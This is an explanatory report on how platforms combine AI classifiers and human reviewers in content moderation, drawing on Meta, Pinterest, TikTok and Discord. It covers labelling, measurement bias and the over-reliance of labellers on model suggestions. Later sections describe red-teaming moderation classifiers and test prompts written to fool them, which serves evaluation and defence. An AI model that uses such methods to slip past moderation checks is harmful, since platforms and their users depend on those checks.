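Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, summarise the interviews as showing that AutoModerator made moderation more efficient but could also create unnecessary work, and that moderators needed better tools to check how their rules performed. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) notes that moderators often have to review what AutoModerator has removed or flagged. They also have to keep updating it as users' language and behaviour change, and answer many messages from people it has wrongly banned, so their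 workload doesn't necessarily fall, as *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) points out.

This upkeep may be tedious, but it keeps moderators familiar with how their rules fail. *The Effects of Machine-Powered Content Moderation* (2022), which used data from 156 Reddit communities, found that moderators who delegated work to machines did 20.2% more to correct members and 14.9% more to support them. This is evidence against the fear that volunteers would lose interest once software took over part of the job, though it doesn't prove that the rules improved.

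Volunteer moderators have power only within their own communities. In Blackwell's workshops, Sarah Gilbert, a researcher and moderator, said that the Reddit employees who dealt with volunteers didn't work with the trust and safety team at all. A volunteer could fix a word filter in minutes but might struggle to get a site-wide rule changed. A company that applies one set of rules to billions of users also can't let every reviewer rewrite them.

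### What stands in for a reviewer's doubt

When software decides, no moderator hesitates over the post, so the platform needs another sign that a case is difficult. The simplest is a confidence threshold, which sends posts with middling scores to human reviewers.

If reviewers see only the posts a classifier is least certain about, they miss the mistakes it makes with confidence. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 posts and passes on the 1,000 about which it is least certain. If it would have got 20% of those wrong, reviewers could prevent 200 mistakes. If it gets 2% of the other 9,000 wrong, nobody checks the resulting 180 mistakes. A model may also do much worse on posts unlike those in its training data, as Lai and colleagues warn, and it might not give those posts uncertain scores.

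A threshold wouldn't have caught the Colombian cartoon. The software had recognised the picture correctly, and the mistake was in the bank.

A platform can instead run two models on the same post and ask a person to decide when they disagree, much as Facebook compared its Tier 3 reviewers. This can expose errors that a model makes with high confidence, if the two models make different mistakes. Models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and a fault in the policy, such as the missing protection for caste, affects every model that follows it.

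Appeals can reveal a mistake even when every model has made it, because they bring in someone who knows what the post meant. When Klonick was writing, Facebook allowed appeals only for whole profiles and pages, so it had no such check on the removal of individual posts. Facebook announced a wider appeals process in 2018.

Many people still won't appeal, perhaps because they don't notice the removal, don't understand it or expect to lose. In the cartoon case, Meta barred the Board from disclosing how many posts it had removed, so the public can't tell whether the 215 appeals came from most of the affected users or only a few. Appeals also provide little information about harmful posts that stay up, since the people who wrote them have nothing to appeal.

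An appeal is also less useful when the user can't explain it. Casey Fiesler, a researcher who took part in Blackwell's workshops, had heard from other TikTok creators that they used to be able to give a reason on the appeal form but later had only a button. The company could learn from the button that someone disagreed, but not that "shoga" had meant "friend".

User reports can catch harmful posts that the software missed, but they are noisy. Klonick wrote that Facebook's users flagged over a million items a day, most of which broke no rule. Many reports came from quarrels or differences of opinion. Users are also least likely to report a post when everyone who sees it approves of it, as in a private group of extremists.

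Even a justified report may be closed without review. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an account that posted AI-generated images of Indian women. A user reported one image as pornography, and Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the user went to the Oversight Board and the Board took the case. Few people are likely to pursue a report that far when the image is of someone else.

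A reviewer can also explain a doubt. The Kenyan reviewer could have escalated the ochre dance with a note that it was part of a festival, while a score of 0.6 gives the policy team no such context. An operator can get more from a language model by asking it to flag any post that the policy doesn't settle and to explain the problem. But a model's stated reasons can change while its decisions stay much the same, as in Chance and Chang's audit, so a sensible explanation isn't reliable evidence of how the model reached its answer.

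### Correct decisions that never took effect

In 2026, thousands of people lost their accounts on the chat service Discord, even though it had the human check that many critics of automation want. Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. In a statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), Discord acknowledged that this matching produces false positives and said that a member of its trust and safety team therefore always reviews flagged content before the company takes any action. The system is meant to pause the user's uploads until that review.

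A bug made Discord's moderation system ban accounts. Staff then reviewed and cleared the accounts, but the same bug kept the bans from being lifted. The bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 over one weekend in early July. That weekend's images included grids such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One user reported being permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

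The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) reasonably lists the case as a failure of automated moderation, though Discord's explanation involves image matching and a software bug rather than a language model's judgment. If Discord's account is right, its reviewers did their job but their decisions had no effect, and for about two months nobody with the power to fix this seems to have noticed. Discord admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner. An audit that only compared reviewers' decisions with the correct ones would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would also have had to check whether the accounts were working again.

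Discord says it has restored every affected account. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a note added to the company's post on X disputed this. The affected accounts are a tiny share of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but a false accusation of sharing child abuse material is serious for anyone accused.

### Testing a draft rule on thousands of posts

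Language models may also make the policy process much faster. Under the older system, a policy writer drafted a rule, trainers taught it to reviewers, and the company learned of its flaws from the reviewers' mistakes. Facebook's catch-all rule on sexual pictures failed within a day or two, but by then the team had removed users' photographs.

A policy writer can use a language model to test a draft rule before it takes effect. Suppose she runs the current rule and her draft on 10,000 old posts, and they give different results for 300. At a minute each, she can read all 300 in five hours. She might find that a rule against threats also catches song lyrics, add an exception, and run the test again the next day.

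Testing a rule on a model is especially informative if the same model will later enforce it. The writer can then test the actual model with the actual instructions, whereas a trial with twenty reviewers may not predict what thousands of others will do. The result is less reliable if people will still make the decisions. A model might have interpreted "sexual" much as Facebook's Californian staff did, in which case the test would not have revealed that a team in India would remove pictures of kissing.

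Faster tests could also help companies use knowledge they have wasted. One of Blackwell's participants had built dictionaries of homophobic and transphobic terms from the Middle East for Facebook, without pay, and had never seen the company use them. A policy writer could now add such a list to a model's instructions and see the same day which decisions changed.

An experiment by Lai and colleagues offers some support for this approach, although it tested rules about when to trust a model rather than draft policies. They recruited 240 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants, most of whom could see the model's predictions, searched for keywords in real comments and chose those for which they thought the model was reliable. If someone chose a particular insult, the system would act on a comment containing it only when the model also judged the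 comment toxic.

These rules gave higher precision than the model alone, even though the people who wrote them had no special training in moderation. Combined with a model trained on comments from the same community, they also outperformed ordinary keyword rules, but when the model was trained on different material, they helped less than keyword rules did. The models are now old, and the experiment put little weight on toxic comments that contained none of the chosen words.

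Lai's team also tried a version of its model in a real Reddit community. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. Unlike most contracted reviewers, they could see the mistakes and had the authority to stop them.

Testing speeds up a policy writer's work once she has decided to look into a problem, but she first has to know that the problem exists. A test on old posts won't reveal a gap in the policy if neither she nor the model is checking for it. A language model could help here too, by sorting thousands of appeals and showing that many concern the same cartoon or word. Meta's much simpler alert did this in the Colombian case, but the image still stayed in the bank.

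The policy writer must also tell which of the 300 changed decisions are improvements. If the draft rule concerns insults in Sheng, the Nairobi slang, a policy writer in California could read every post and still be unable to tell. She would have to ask someone who speaks Sheng, and until recently the company might have had a few Sheng speakers reviewing posts.

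## Who decides what the right answer is: labels, tests and error rates

Someone has to decide the right answers, called reference labels, before anyone can tell whether a draft rule or a new model makes better decisions. A classifier learns from one set of labels, and engineers test it on another before it goes live. Staff then keep labelling fresh samples to check that the model still works and to calculate the error rates the company publishes.

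A model trained on a wrong label may learn the mistake. If a test uses a wrong label, a model scores higher by repeating the labellers' mistake than by avoiding it.

### How Pinterest makes its reference labels

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) ranks the image-sharing service's labellers by how far the company can trust them. Policy experts, who write the rules and make the final decision on what they mean, are at the top, followed by highly trained specialists and then experienced reviewers who oversee the rest. Ordinary reviewers, classifiers and language models are at the bottom because they make more mistakes, though they can label far more posts. The specialists label a fairly small "golden set" of posts, and Pinterest scores the people and models at the bottom against it.

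Specialists are too expensive to use on random posts, most of which would be harmless and easy to judge. Pinterest's software therefore looks for posts unlike those already in the golden set, which by design contains more rare material and edge cases than users normally see.

A specialist's skill makes the most difference in edge cases, since almost anyone can label an obvious piece of pornography correctly. Suppose two models differ only on 50 borderline posts, of which model A gets 40 right and model B gets 30. If the labels for those posts are wrong 30% of the time at random, A's measured score falls to about 31 and B's to about 27, so A's lead shrinks from 10 posts to about 4. If the labellers tend to misread the same posts as B, B may even score higher than A.

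Pinterest also measures how often labellers agree, using Cohen's kappa. This is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the share of posts on which two labellers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two labellers who each removed 10% of posts at random would agree 82% of the time, so if they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is only 0.5. A low kappa suggests that the policy is unclear or the training has failed. If kappa is high but the labels often differ from the golden set, the labellers have probably all misunderstood a rule in the same way.

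Reference labels also go out of date. When Pinterest changes a policy, specialists relabel the existing golden set under the new rules. This shows how many posts get a different label before anyone enforces the change. The company also periodically reruns the same model with the same instructions on an unchanged set. If the score changes, the cause is probably a technical fault.

On adult content, Tian and colleagues found that language models did about as well as one non-expert reviewer but not as well as specialists. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, repeated the comparison at Pinterest with newer models and two policies. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.2 points above a single trained reviewer on one policy and 2.4 points above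 on the other. A majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above the single reviewer, so whether the model outperformed humans depended on whether it was compared with one person or three. Other models did much worse. On the first policy, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below the single reviewer's. Stronger models have come out since, but it still makes sense for Pinterest to test every update against the golden set, as it does now.

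### When the labellers disagree

Researchers outside the platforms often can't afford specialists, so they pay several members of the public to label each post and take the majority answer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) checks this method on hate speech on TikTok. An expert labelled 120 posts without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, but with a language model on only 75.8%. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the posts where it was unanimous, but on only 71.8% of those where it was split. The crowd seems to have been a good substitute for the expert mainly when the post was easy, though this was only one expert, who may have been wrong about the disputed posts.

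*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that, for harmful posts about American elections, a majority vote of several language models generally matched the human majority better than a single model did, particularly when the models came from different families. Using several models is therefore a cheaper way to get the human majority's answer, but that answer may still be wrong in a hard case.

Specialists can also disagree about the right label. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of unhelpful patterns of thinking, three experts reviewed 101 texts on which a model's labels differed from the original human ones. Their choices were split almost evenly between the two sets of labels. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.44 for one pair of experts and only 0.16 and 0.11 for the other two pairs, so a different panel might well have produced different reference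 labels.

A platform has an advantage over these researchers because it makes the rules. If its specialists disagree about whether a joke counts as harassment, the policy team can decide what the company wants to allow and write the answer down. But the team can't make a rule to settle whether "shoga" meant "friend" in a particular Tanzanian comment.

If testers drop disputed posts and keep only those with a clear answer, the test can overstate how well a model will handle the posts that most need judgment. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models on social media posts. The larger models tended to do best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed.

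### How Meta measures its own precision

Meta's error rates, the best known in moderation, still depend on people judging posts. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples posts it has acted against, and people label each one as violating or not. Measured precision is the share they confirm as violating. Two people may review the same post, with a third breaking the tie if they disagree. Meta reports the result as a range with 95% confidence because the sample may be unrepresentative.

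Meta acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes, but says that these typically don't affect the measurement. A simple formula shows when they would:

measured precision = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is true precision, s is the chance that a labeller confirms a real violation, and f is the chance that a labeller confirms a violation in a post that broke no rule.

Suppose true precision is 0.91, and labellers confirm 97% of real violations and wrongly confirm 10% of the other posts. In a sample of 1,000 removed posts, 910 really broke the rules, and the labellers confirm about 883 of them. They also confirm 9 of the 90 that Meta should have left up. Measured precision is therefore 892 out of 1,000, or about 0.89, slightly below the true 0.91.

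Now suppose the labellers start to defer to the model that removed the posts. They confirm 99% of the real violations (s = 0.99) and 60% of the mistakes (f = 0.60), which is about 901 real violations and 54 mistakes. Measured precision rises to just over 0.95. The platform appears to have halved its error rate, although it is removing the same posts.

The 95% range does not account for this. With a sample of 10,000 posts, it would run from about 95.1% to 95.9%, well above the true figure of 91%. A larger sample would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

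A third labeller helps if all three are careful and make their mistakes independently. In the first case, taking the majority answer cuts the share of wrongly confirmed posts from 10% to 2.8%, and measured precision is correct at 0.91. But in the second case, each labeller confirms a mistake more often than not, so the majority confirms it even more often, about 65% of the time. Adding the third labeller then makes measured precision less accurate, raising it to about 0.97.

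A company that knows s and f can calculate the true figure by subtracting f from the measured figure and dividing the result by s − f, a standard correction that Dobi and colleagues describe. But s and f are hard to keep up to date. If the company still used the error rates from the first case, it would "correct" the inflated 0.95 to about 0.98. To find the real error rates, it would need better labellers to check the first ones' work.

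### What people do when they can see the model's answer

The 60% in the example is invented. Meta hasn't said in its description of the method whether its labellers can see the original decision. Even if they can't, a labeller who knows that the sample consists of removed posts has a strong hint of what it was.

Experiments suggest that hints from an AI model can matter a great deal when people label text. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions. Five people read each excerpt and chose which themes it contained, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

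Without suggestions, the human majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 score of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

The participants did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. They felt more confident with the suggestions but worked no faster. Unanimous agreement rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. A company that treated low agreement between labellers as a warning sign would have thought quality was improving.

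This experiment can't show how many of the changes were mistakes, because the task was subjective and GPT-4 may sometimes have noticed a theme that people had missed. The participants were also not specialists, who might reject bad suggestions more readily. On moderation itself, *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions.

Workload probably makes reviewers more likely to defer to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many review queues also discourage extra effort, as with the Indian reviewer who skipped decisions that took extra steps.

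These findings affect how much weight to give reports that experts agree with a model. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a test of moderation models on financial, medical and legal material, a group of language models supplied the first labels, which experts then audited and refined. Agreement was very high. The models may have been right, but the experts had started from the models' answers. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) handles the problem better. Its annotators first judged examples of social bias without seeing the model's labels. When they later saw the model's label and reasoning for the cases where they had disagreed, they accepted many of its answers, but the paper warns against treating this as independent agreement.

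### How labelling changes prevalence

Labellers' mistakes can distort measured prevalence even more than they distort measured precision, because almost everything in the sample is harmless. Dobi and colleagues use the same formula, with prevalence in place of precision. Suppose 1,000 of every million views go to rule-breaking posts, a prevalence of 0.1%. A labeller who recognises 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would count 900 real violations and 999 false ones. Measured prevalence would be 0.19%, nearly double the true figure.

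This helps explain how changes in reviewer training and workflow could raise Meta's estimate of nudity on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta had largely blamed similar changes for higher prevalence of adult nudity and of violent and graphic content on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying and harassment on Facebook.

The last-quarter rise on Instagram was about 0.035 percentage points, or 350 more views per million, but users may have seen no more nudity than before. The retrained labellers may have caught violations that others had missed, in which case Meta's earlier figures were too low. Or they may have wrongly flagged about one more harmless view in every 3,000, which would be enough to produce the whole increase. Meta's account supports the first explanation, but the published numbers fit both.

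In March 2026, Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, covering the first half of 2026, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement. In the overview, it didn't mention how much of the labelling AI had done. If a company changes its enforcement and its measurement at the same time, an outsider can't easily tell which change moved the prevalence figure.

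The risk is greatest if the same model both removes posts and labels the sample used to measure prevalence. For example, out of every million views, 1,000 might be of posts that break the rules, including 400 of posts with a coded insult that the model fails to detect. The model removes the posts behind the other 600 views. If it then labels a sample of the remaining views, it will report a prevalence of zero, when the true figure is about 0.04%.

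Pinterest automates the measurement more safely. Its language models have replaced majority votes of three people, which Tian and colleagues say cut the cost more than thirtyfold. Pinterest can now measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. It uses the scores from its enforcement models only to choose which posts to sample, corrects for that choice, and has a separate language model label the posts. People also label a random part of each day's sample. In the coded-insult example, they could notice the violations the models missed, if they recognised the insult.

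When a post with many views keeps turning up as a violation, specialists also decide whether it reveals an unclear policy, a new threat or a mistake by the model. The policy team can therefore learn of a problem through measurement even when no reviewer has escalated it, though someone still has to understand the post.

### Meta's claim to do better than people

Meta's most direct argument for replacing reviewers is that its models perform better. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement Meta gave to the Guardian in November 2026, which said that "on average these systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" when enforcing the rules, and find 10 percent more actual violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, dates these results to tests since March.

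Suppose reviewers remove 720 violations and 80 harmless posts. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the model would remove 792 violations and about 70 harmless posts. This improvement is useful, and it's plausible because a model trained on the decisions of many reviewers can average out some of their individual mistakes, much as three of Pinterest's reviewers did better together than one alone.

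But "humans" could mean a contractor with 19 seconds for each post or a specialist who can see the whole conversation. Meta says it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and also requires the model to do consistently better than current enforcement methods. This may mean that the reviewers' decisions count as the right answers and the existing system's score is the one to beat. Meta didn't make clear in its statement to the Guardian whether the 13% comes from such a test.

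The source of the right answers matters because a small bias in choosing them could produce the model's whole advantage. Suppose a model and a group of reviewers each make 100 mistakes, never on the same post, and a referee decides who was right whenever they disagree. If the referee can see which answer is the model's and wrongly accepts 7 of its mistakes, the model will appear to have made 93 mistakes and the reviewers 107. The model would then seem to make 13% fewer mistakes, although the two were equally good. Nothing suggests that this happened at Meta, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing who the referees were and what they saw.

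Averages can also hide where a model fails. If a model cut mistakes in widely used languages from 800 to 610 but raised them in smaller languages from 200 to 260, the total would still fall by 13%. Meta's statement gave no breakdown by language or policy, and no sample size or margin of error. Employees told the Guardian that the systems had particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English.

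According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on past appeal decisions. Appeals include few harmful posts that reviewers wrongly left up, and some of the decisions were wrong, as with the five failed appeals over the Colombian cartoon. If Meta also tested the models on past appeals, a good score would partly reflect how well they predicted its former reviewers' decisions, including the mistakes. Testing on appeals left out of the training data would keep the models from scoring well by memorising the answers, but they could still score well by repeating the reviewers' habits.

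According to heise online, Meta insiders complained that the company lacked sufficient metrics to judge how its models perform, which Meta denies. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board raised the issue soon after Meta announced its plans. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged the company to publish its test results, including those from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also offered to assess the systems independently.

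### Testing models with far fewer reviewers

Reviewers' decisions train the models that then replace the reviewers. If models also label the tests, evaluation may become circular, with a company checking its models' decisions against labels that models produced.

A test can avoid this without a large review workforce, because it needs only a sample of independent judgments. The easiest safeguard is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research showing that this reduces over-reliance. The model can still help afterwards. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which sorted texts in several languages by what they revealed about the speaker, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own choice. The output then helped them notice examples they had overlooked, such as an Italian complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

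A platform could go further and mix the removed posts with posts it had left up, so that labellers couldn't assume every post was a violation. It could also add posts that specialists had already judged harmless. The share of those that labellers wrongly confirmed would estimate f, and a sudden rise would suggest that they had begun to defer.

Panels of specialists are harder to assemble, so it makes sense to save them for difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes using disagreement between models to choose which labels in a codebook get an expert's attention. A platform would still need to give its panel some randomly chosen posts, because models can agree and all be wrong. When the panel disagrees, recording the disagreement is more honest than forcing a single answer.

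Some moderation decisions can be tested without anyone's opinion of the post. If an account claims to belong to a celebrity, the celebrity can say whether it does, and a scam eventually leaves victims who have lost money. Meta reports that its AI reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on reference labels. But reports can also fall because people stop bothering to make them, and Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports at Pinterest. For a reclaimed slur or a piece of satire, there may be no later event that reveals the right answer.

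The number of reviewers a company needs depends on what it wants to measure and how accurately. To estimate an overall precision of about 91% to within one percentage point, it would need to sample roughly 3,150 removed posts. If three people each spent a minute on every post, that would take about 157 hours, or a week's work for four people. Measuring a false-positive rate of around 0.1% to within 0.02 points would require a much larger sample, about 96,000 harmless posts with reliable labels.

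The overall figure is a poor guide to any one language or policy. To get the same one-point accuracy for each of ten policies in each of 50 languages, the company would need nearly 1.6 million labelled posts. It could accept wider margins or concentrate on where mistakes do the most harm, but it would still need labellers who know each language it tests.

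## Spotting new kinds of abuse and testing the classifiers

Labellers can mark a post as a violation only if a rule covers it. *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated videos on TikTok in which food takes on a human form and someone then eats it. The videos can be disturbing, but they fit no definition in the company's guidance. A labeller who followed the guidance correctly would have marked them as normal, and a classifier trained on those labels would have learned not to flag them.

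### From an odd video to a trained model

Yu and colleagues, who work at TikTok, describe how the company has usually dealt with new problems. Users report suspicious videos, and moderators find others by searching. Someone has to notice that the videos are related and work out their purpose. In one case, creators were using stickers with the hashtag "teamwork" to coax people into liking or following them. A content governance team then decides whether the problem is widespread and harmful enough to need a rule, and writes a definition. Annotators learn the definition and label videos, and engineers train a model on the labeled videos.

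The whole process often takes several months, while imitations of a new video can flood TikTok within days. Yu and colleagues don't say which step takes longest.

A good name for the problem can also help software detect it. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) gave small language models a few labelled examples of illicit advertising and asked them to classify other posts. When the labels described the content, the models wrongly flagged 8% of harmless posts, compared with 42% without such labels.

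### The monkey emoji

Racist users have long used the monkey emoji to insult Black people. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) cites a study of tweets sent to footballers in 2020, in which 29% of the racially abusive posts took the form of emojis. Meta's public rules prohibit comparing Black people to apes, and its internal guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible example. Someone has therefore noticed the abuse, understood it and written a rule, though the Board doesn't say when Meta's guidance was written.

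In May 2025, a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film scene in which two characters, labelled Barcelona and Real Madrid, fight over a monkey. The text referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and the caption was a single monkey emoji. That month, someone on Instagram used the same emoji to refer to Black people in a comment under an Irish user's video condemning racism.

Meta's classifier scored the Brazilian post as harmless. It couldn't confirm that the Instagram comment was in English, so it took no action. Twelve people reported the first post and 62 the second, but both stayed up, even after human reviewers considered appeals. Meta's explanations included incomplete reviews and a fault that sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Meta removed both posts in July, about two months after they appeared, because the Board had taken the cases. The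 Board published its decision in February 2026.

The reviewers had the right guidance and still got both posts wrong, so this case doesn't show that human review works well. The emoji is also difficult to judge. When the Board looked at popular public posts containing it, most showed actual monkeys or harmless pranks. Some posts about Black people used it as an insult, others used it to condemn racism, and some users who appeared to be Black used it to joke about themselves.

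The Board asked Meta to audit its training data. Meta replied in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, last updated in April 2026) that it generally updates this data every day, partly from user reports. But if Meta had used the reviewers' decisions in these two cases as training data, it would have trained its classifier to accept both posts.

Meta also plans to train its classifiers on samples of posts that its newer AI has acted against. Meta says the newer AI adapts better to changing slang and emoji meanings, and language models played no part in the two mistaken decisions. But if the newer AI misses a code word, those samples may never include posts that use it.

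People outside the company often notice such codes first. CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, sent the Board a list of words and emojis that users had turned into codes for Jews (*Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta Oversight Board Cases Involving Coded Language*). SMEX, a digital rights group for West Asia and North Africa, has warned that incitement against the Druze minority in Syria can be coded. SMEX belongs to Meta's programme for trusted outside partners, but says Meta did not answer a number of its escalations in 2025.

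### Why fresh examples may not help

A conventional classifier can return only the categories its designers gave it. Retraining it on newer posts won't add a category if labellers still follow the old rules.

Coded language is harder still, because the words usually keep their ordinary meanings. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, give the example of "snowflake", which is both a weather term and a political insult. If nearly every "snowflake" in the training data refers to weather, a classifier may treat the word as a sign that a post is harmless. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate speech models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, dropped by more than 10–15% on posts from a different period.

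*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at identifying hateful posts from the later years. The F1 score of GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

Changes in language probably explain only a small part of that fall. One of the weaker models never correctly identified a hateful post, and its other scores imply that hateful posts shrank from about half of the sample to under 30%. When hateful posts become rarer, the same false alarm rate produces more false alarms for each hateful post, which lowers F1. If GPT-4o's error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 would still have dropped to about 0.63.

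Di Bonaventura's team also ran a more convincing test. They took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a new term, such as "doomscrolling", that kept the meaning the same. The change shouldn't affect whether a sentence is hateful, but six of the 20 models changed their answer more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o changed its answer 9.4% of the time. Current models have had years to learn these particular words, but abusers will keep using words that appeared after a model was trained.

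### What language models can discover

A language model can classify posts without examples of every category. Wu and colleagues tested 12 categories of illicit advertising, such as drugs and gambling, leaving each one out of the prompt in turn. Performance fell by less than 6% for more than half the categories. The researchers also had a model generate its own labels for posts. It produced more than 2,900 and merged them into categories. Eight of these, including usury and illegal immigration, were missing from earlier studies.

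These categories were new to the researchers' list, but people have been writing about usury for thousands of years. A code word that a closed group adopted last week would be a much harder test. There may be no text explaining it, so the model would have to infer the meaning from how people use it, as a reviewer does. Once someone works out the meaning, an operator only has to add it to the model's instructions.

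TikTok has automated much of the search for new problems. For clickbait, the system that Yu and colleagues describe goes beyond the written definition and checks whether people's engagement with a video is genuine, whether the video is unfair to other creators and whether it misleads viewers. The system sets aside normal videos and those that existing definitions cover. It then sorts the rest into new problems and variants of known ones, and drafts a definition for each group.

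In tests, this system's F1 score was 26 points higher on clickbait and 22 points higher on disturbing content than that of the best model TikTok had trained on labelled examples. In a live experiment, using its definitions reduced views of videos with new problems by 14.9%. This is good evidence that software can detect a pattern, describe it and draft a rule. Annotators still label the examples, and people still have to review the drafts because some groups may contain harmless videos.

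TikTok's design also needs a separate agent for each broad type of problem, such as one for clickbait and another for disturbing content. A video that is harmful in a way nobody has thought of could get past all of them.

Platforms have good reason to want to find new kinds of abuse faster. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) points out that these models also make it easier for abusers to produce large amounts of unique, personalised material.

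### Red-teaming a moderation system

A random sample of posts shows how often a system fails in ordinary use. In red-teaming, testers look for failures deliberately. They write or collect difficult posts, decide what the right answer should be for each, and see what the system does.

Testers need to look for both missed abuse and wrongful removals, since fixing one can worsen the other. In their audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was allowed. The model's F1 score for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the change also lowered its violation scores for derogatory posts, making it more likely to miss real attacks, and testers who tried only reclaimed posts would not have noticed.

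Trust and safety staff know which kinds of abuse occur and which harmless posts resemble them. Someone who has reviewed abuse of footballers could test a classifier on posts that use the monkey emoji in an insult, in a condemnation of that insult and in a caption for a zoo video. An engineer without that experience might try hundreds of spellings of a known slur and never think of an emoji. Experienced staff also have a better idea of which failures would do the most harm.

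Automated tools can write far more test prompts than people can. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that these tools should make red-teamers more proficient as well as save them time. They discuss testing AI systems in general, but base their warning on the history of content moderation.

In Zhang and colleagues' account, platforms saw human review as a cost and used automation to process more posts faster. Reviewers had to keep up without better support, and many left or sued. Public concern about their mental health presented them mainly as victims, which unintentionally encouraged companies to automate their work instead of improving conditions or making better use of their expertise. Zhang and colleagues think it is still unclear whether automation made moderation more effective.

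They see the same priorities in red-teaming, where companies try to generate as many hostile prompts as they can with minimal money and human time. They would prefer software that introduces new testers to disturbing material gradually, or that produces variations on prompts experts have written. They also want testers to keep real influence over the work and to adapt tests to local conditions that a standard set of attacks would miss.

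How a tool presents its results can affect how much an expert learns from testing a classifier. She might write 20 test posts and have a model turn them into 1,000. If the tool returns only a failure rate, she saves a lot of time but learns little about the classifier. Reading the failures and testing her own explanations for them may make her better at predicting the next one.

This argument is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues base it on history and their earlier research with content workers rather than on a comparison of teams that used different tools. They also acknowledge that red-teaming has no standard measure of success. *Hatevolution* offers some indirect support for their doubts about quantity. It tested four versions of a model that developers had trained on successive rounds of posts written to fool it. All three later versions scored lower than the first on the Reddit posts.

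### Five commercial services, tested in 2024

Many websites buy moderation from another company, whose service scores each post for hate speech and other categories. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The audit drew on four collections of English text with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. The table gives error rates for two of these collections, one of short posts with mostly explicit hate and the other focused on stereotypes and implied hate.

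| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implied: harmless posts flagged | Implied: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
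| Perspective API | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services missed more hate when it was implied and flagged more harmless posts in the explicit collection. Most did better on longer comments, where Amazon's service flagged 7.5% of harmless comments and missed 8.1% of hateful ones.

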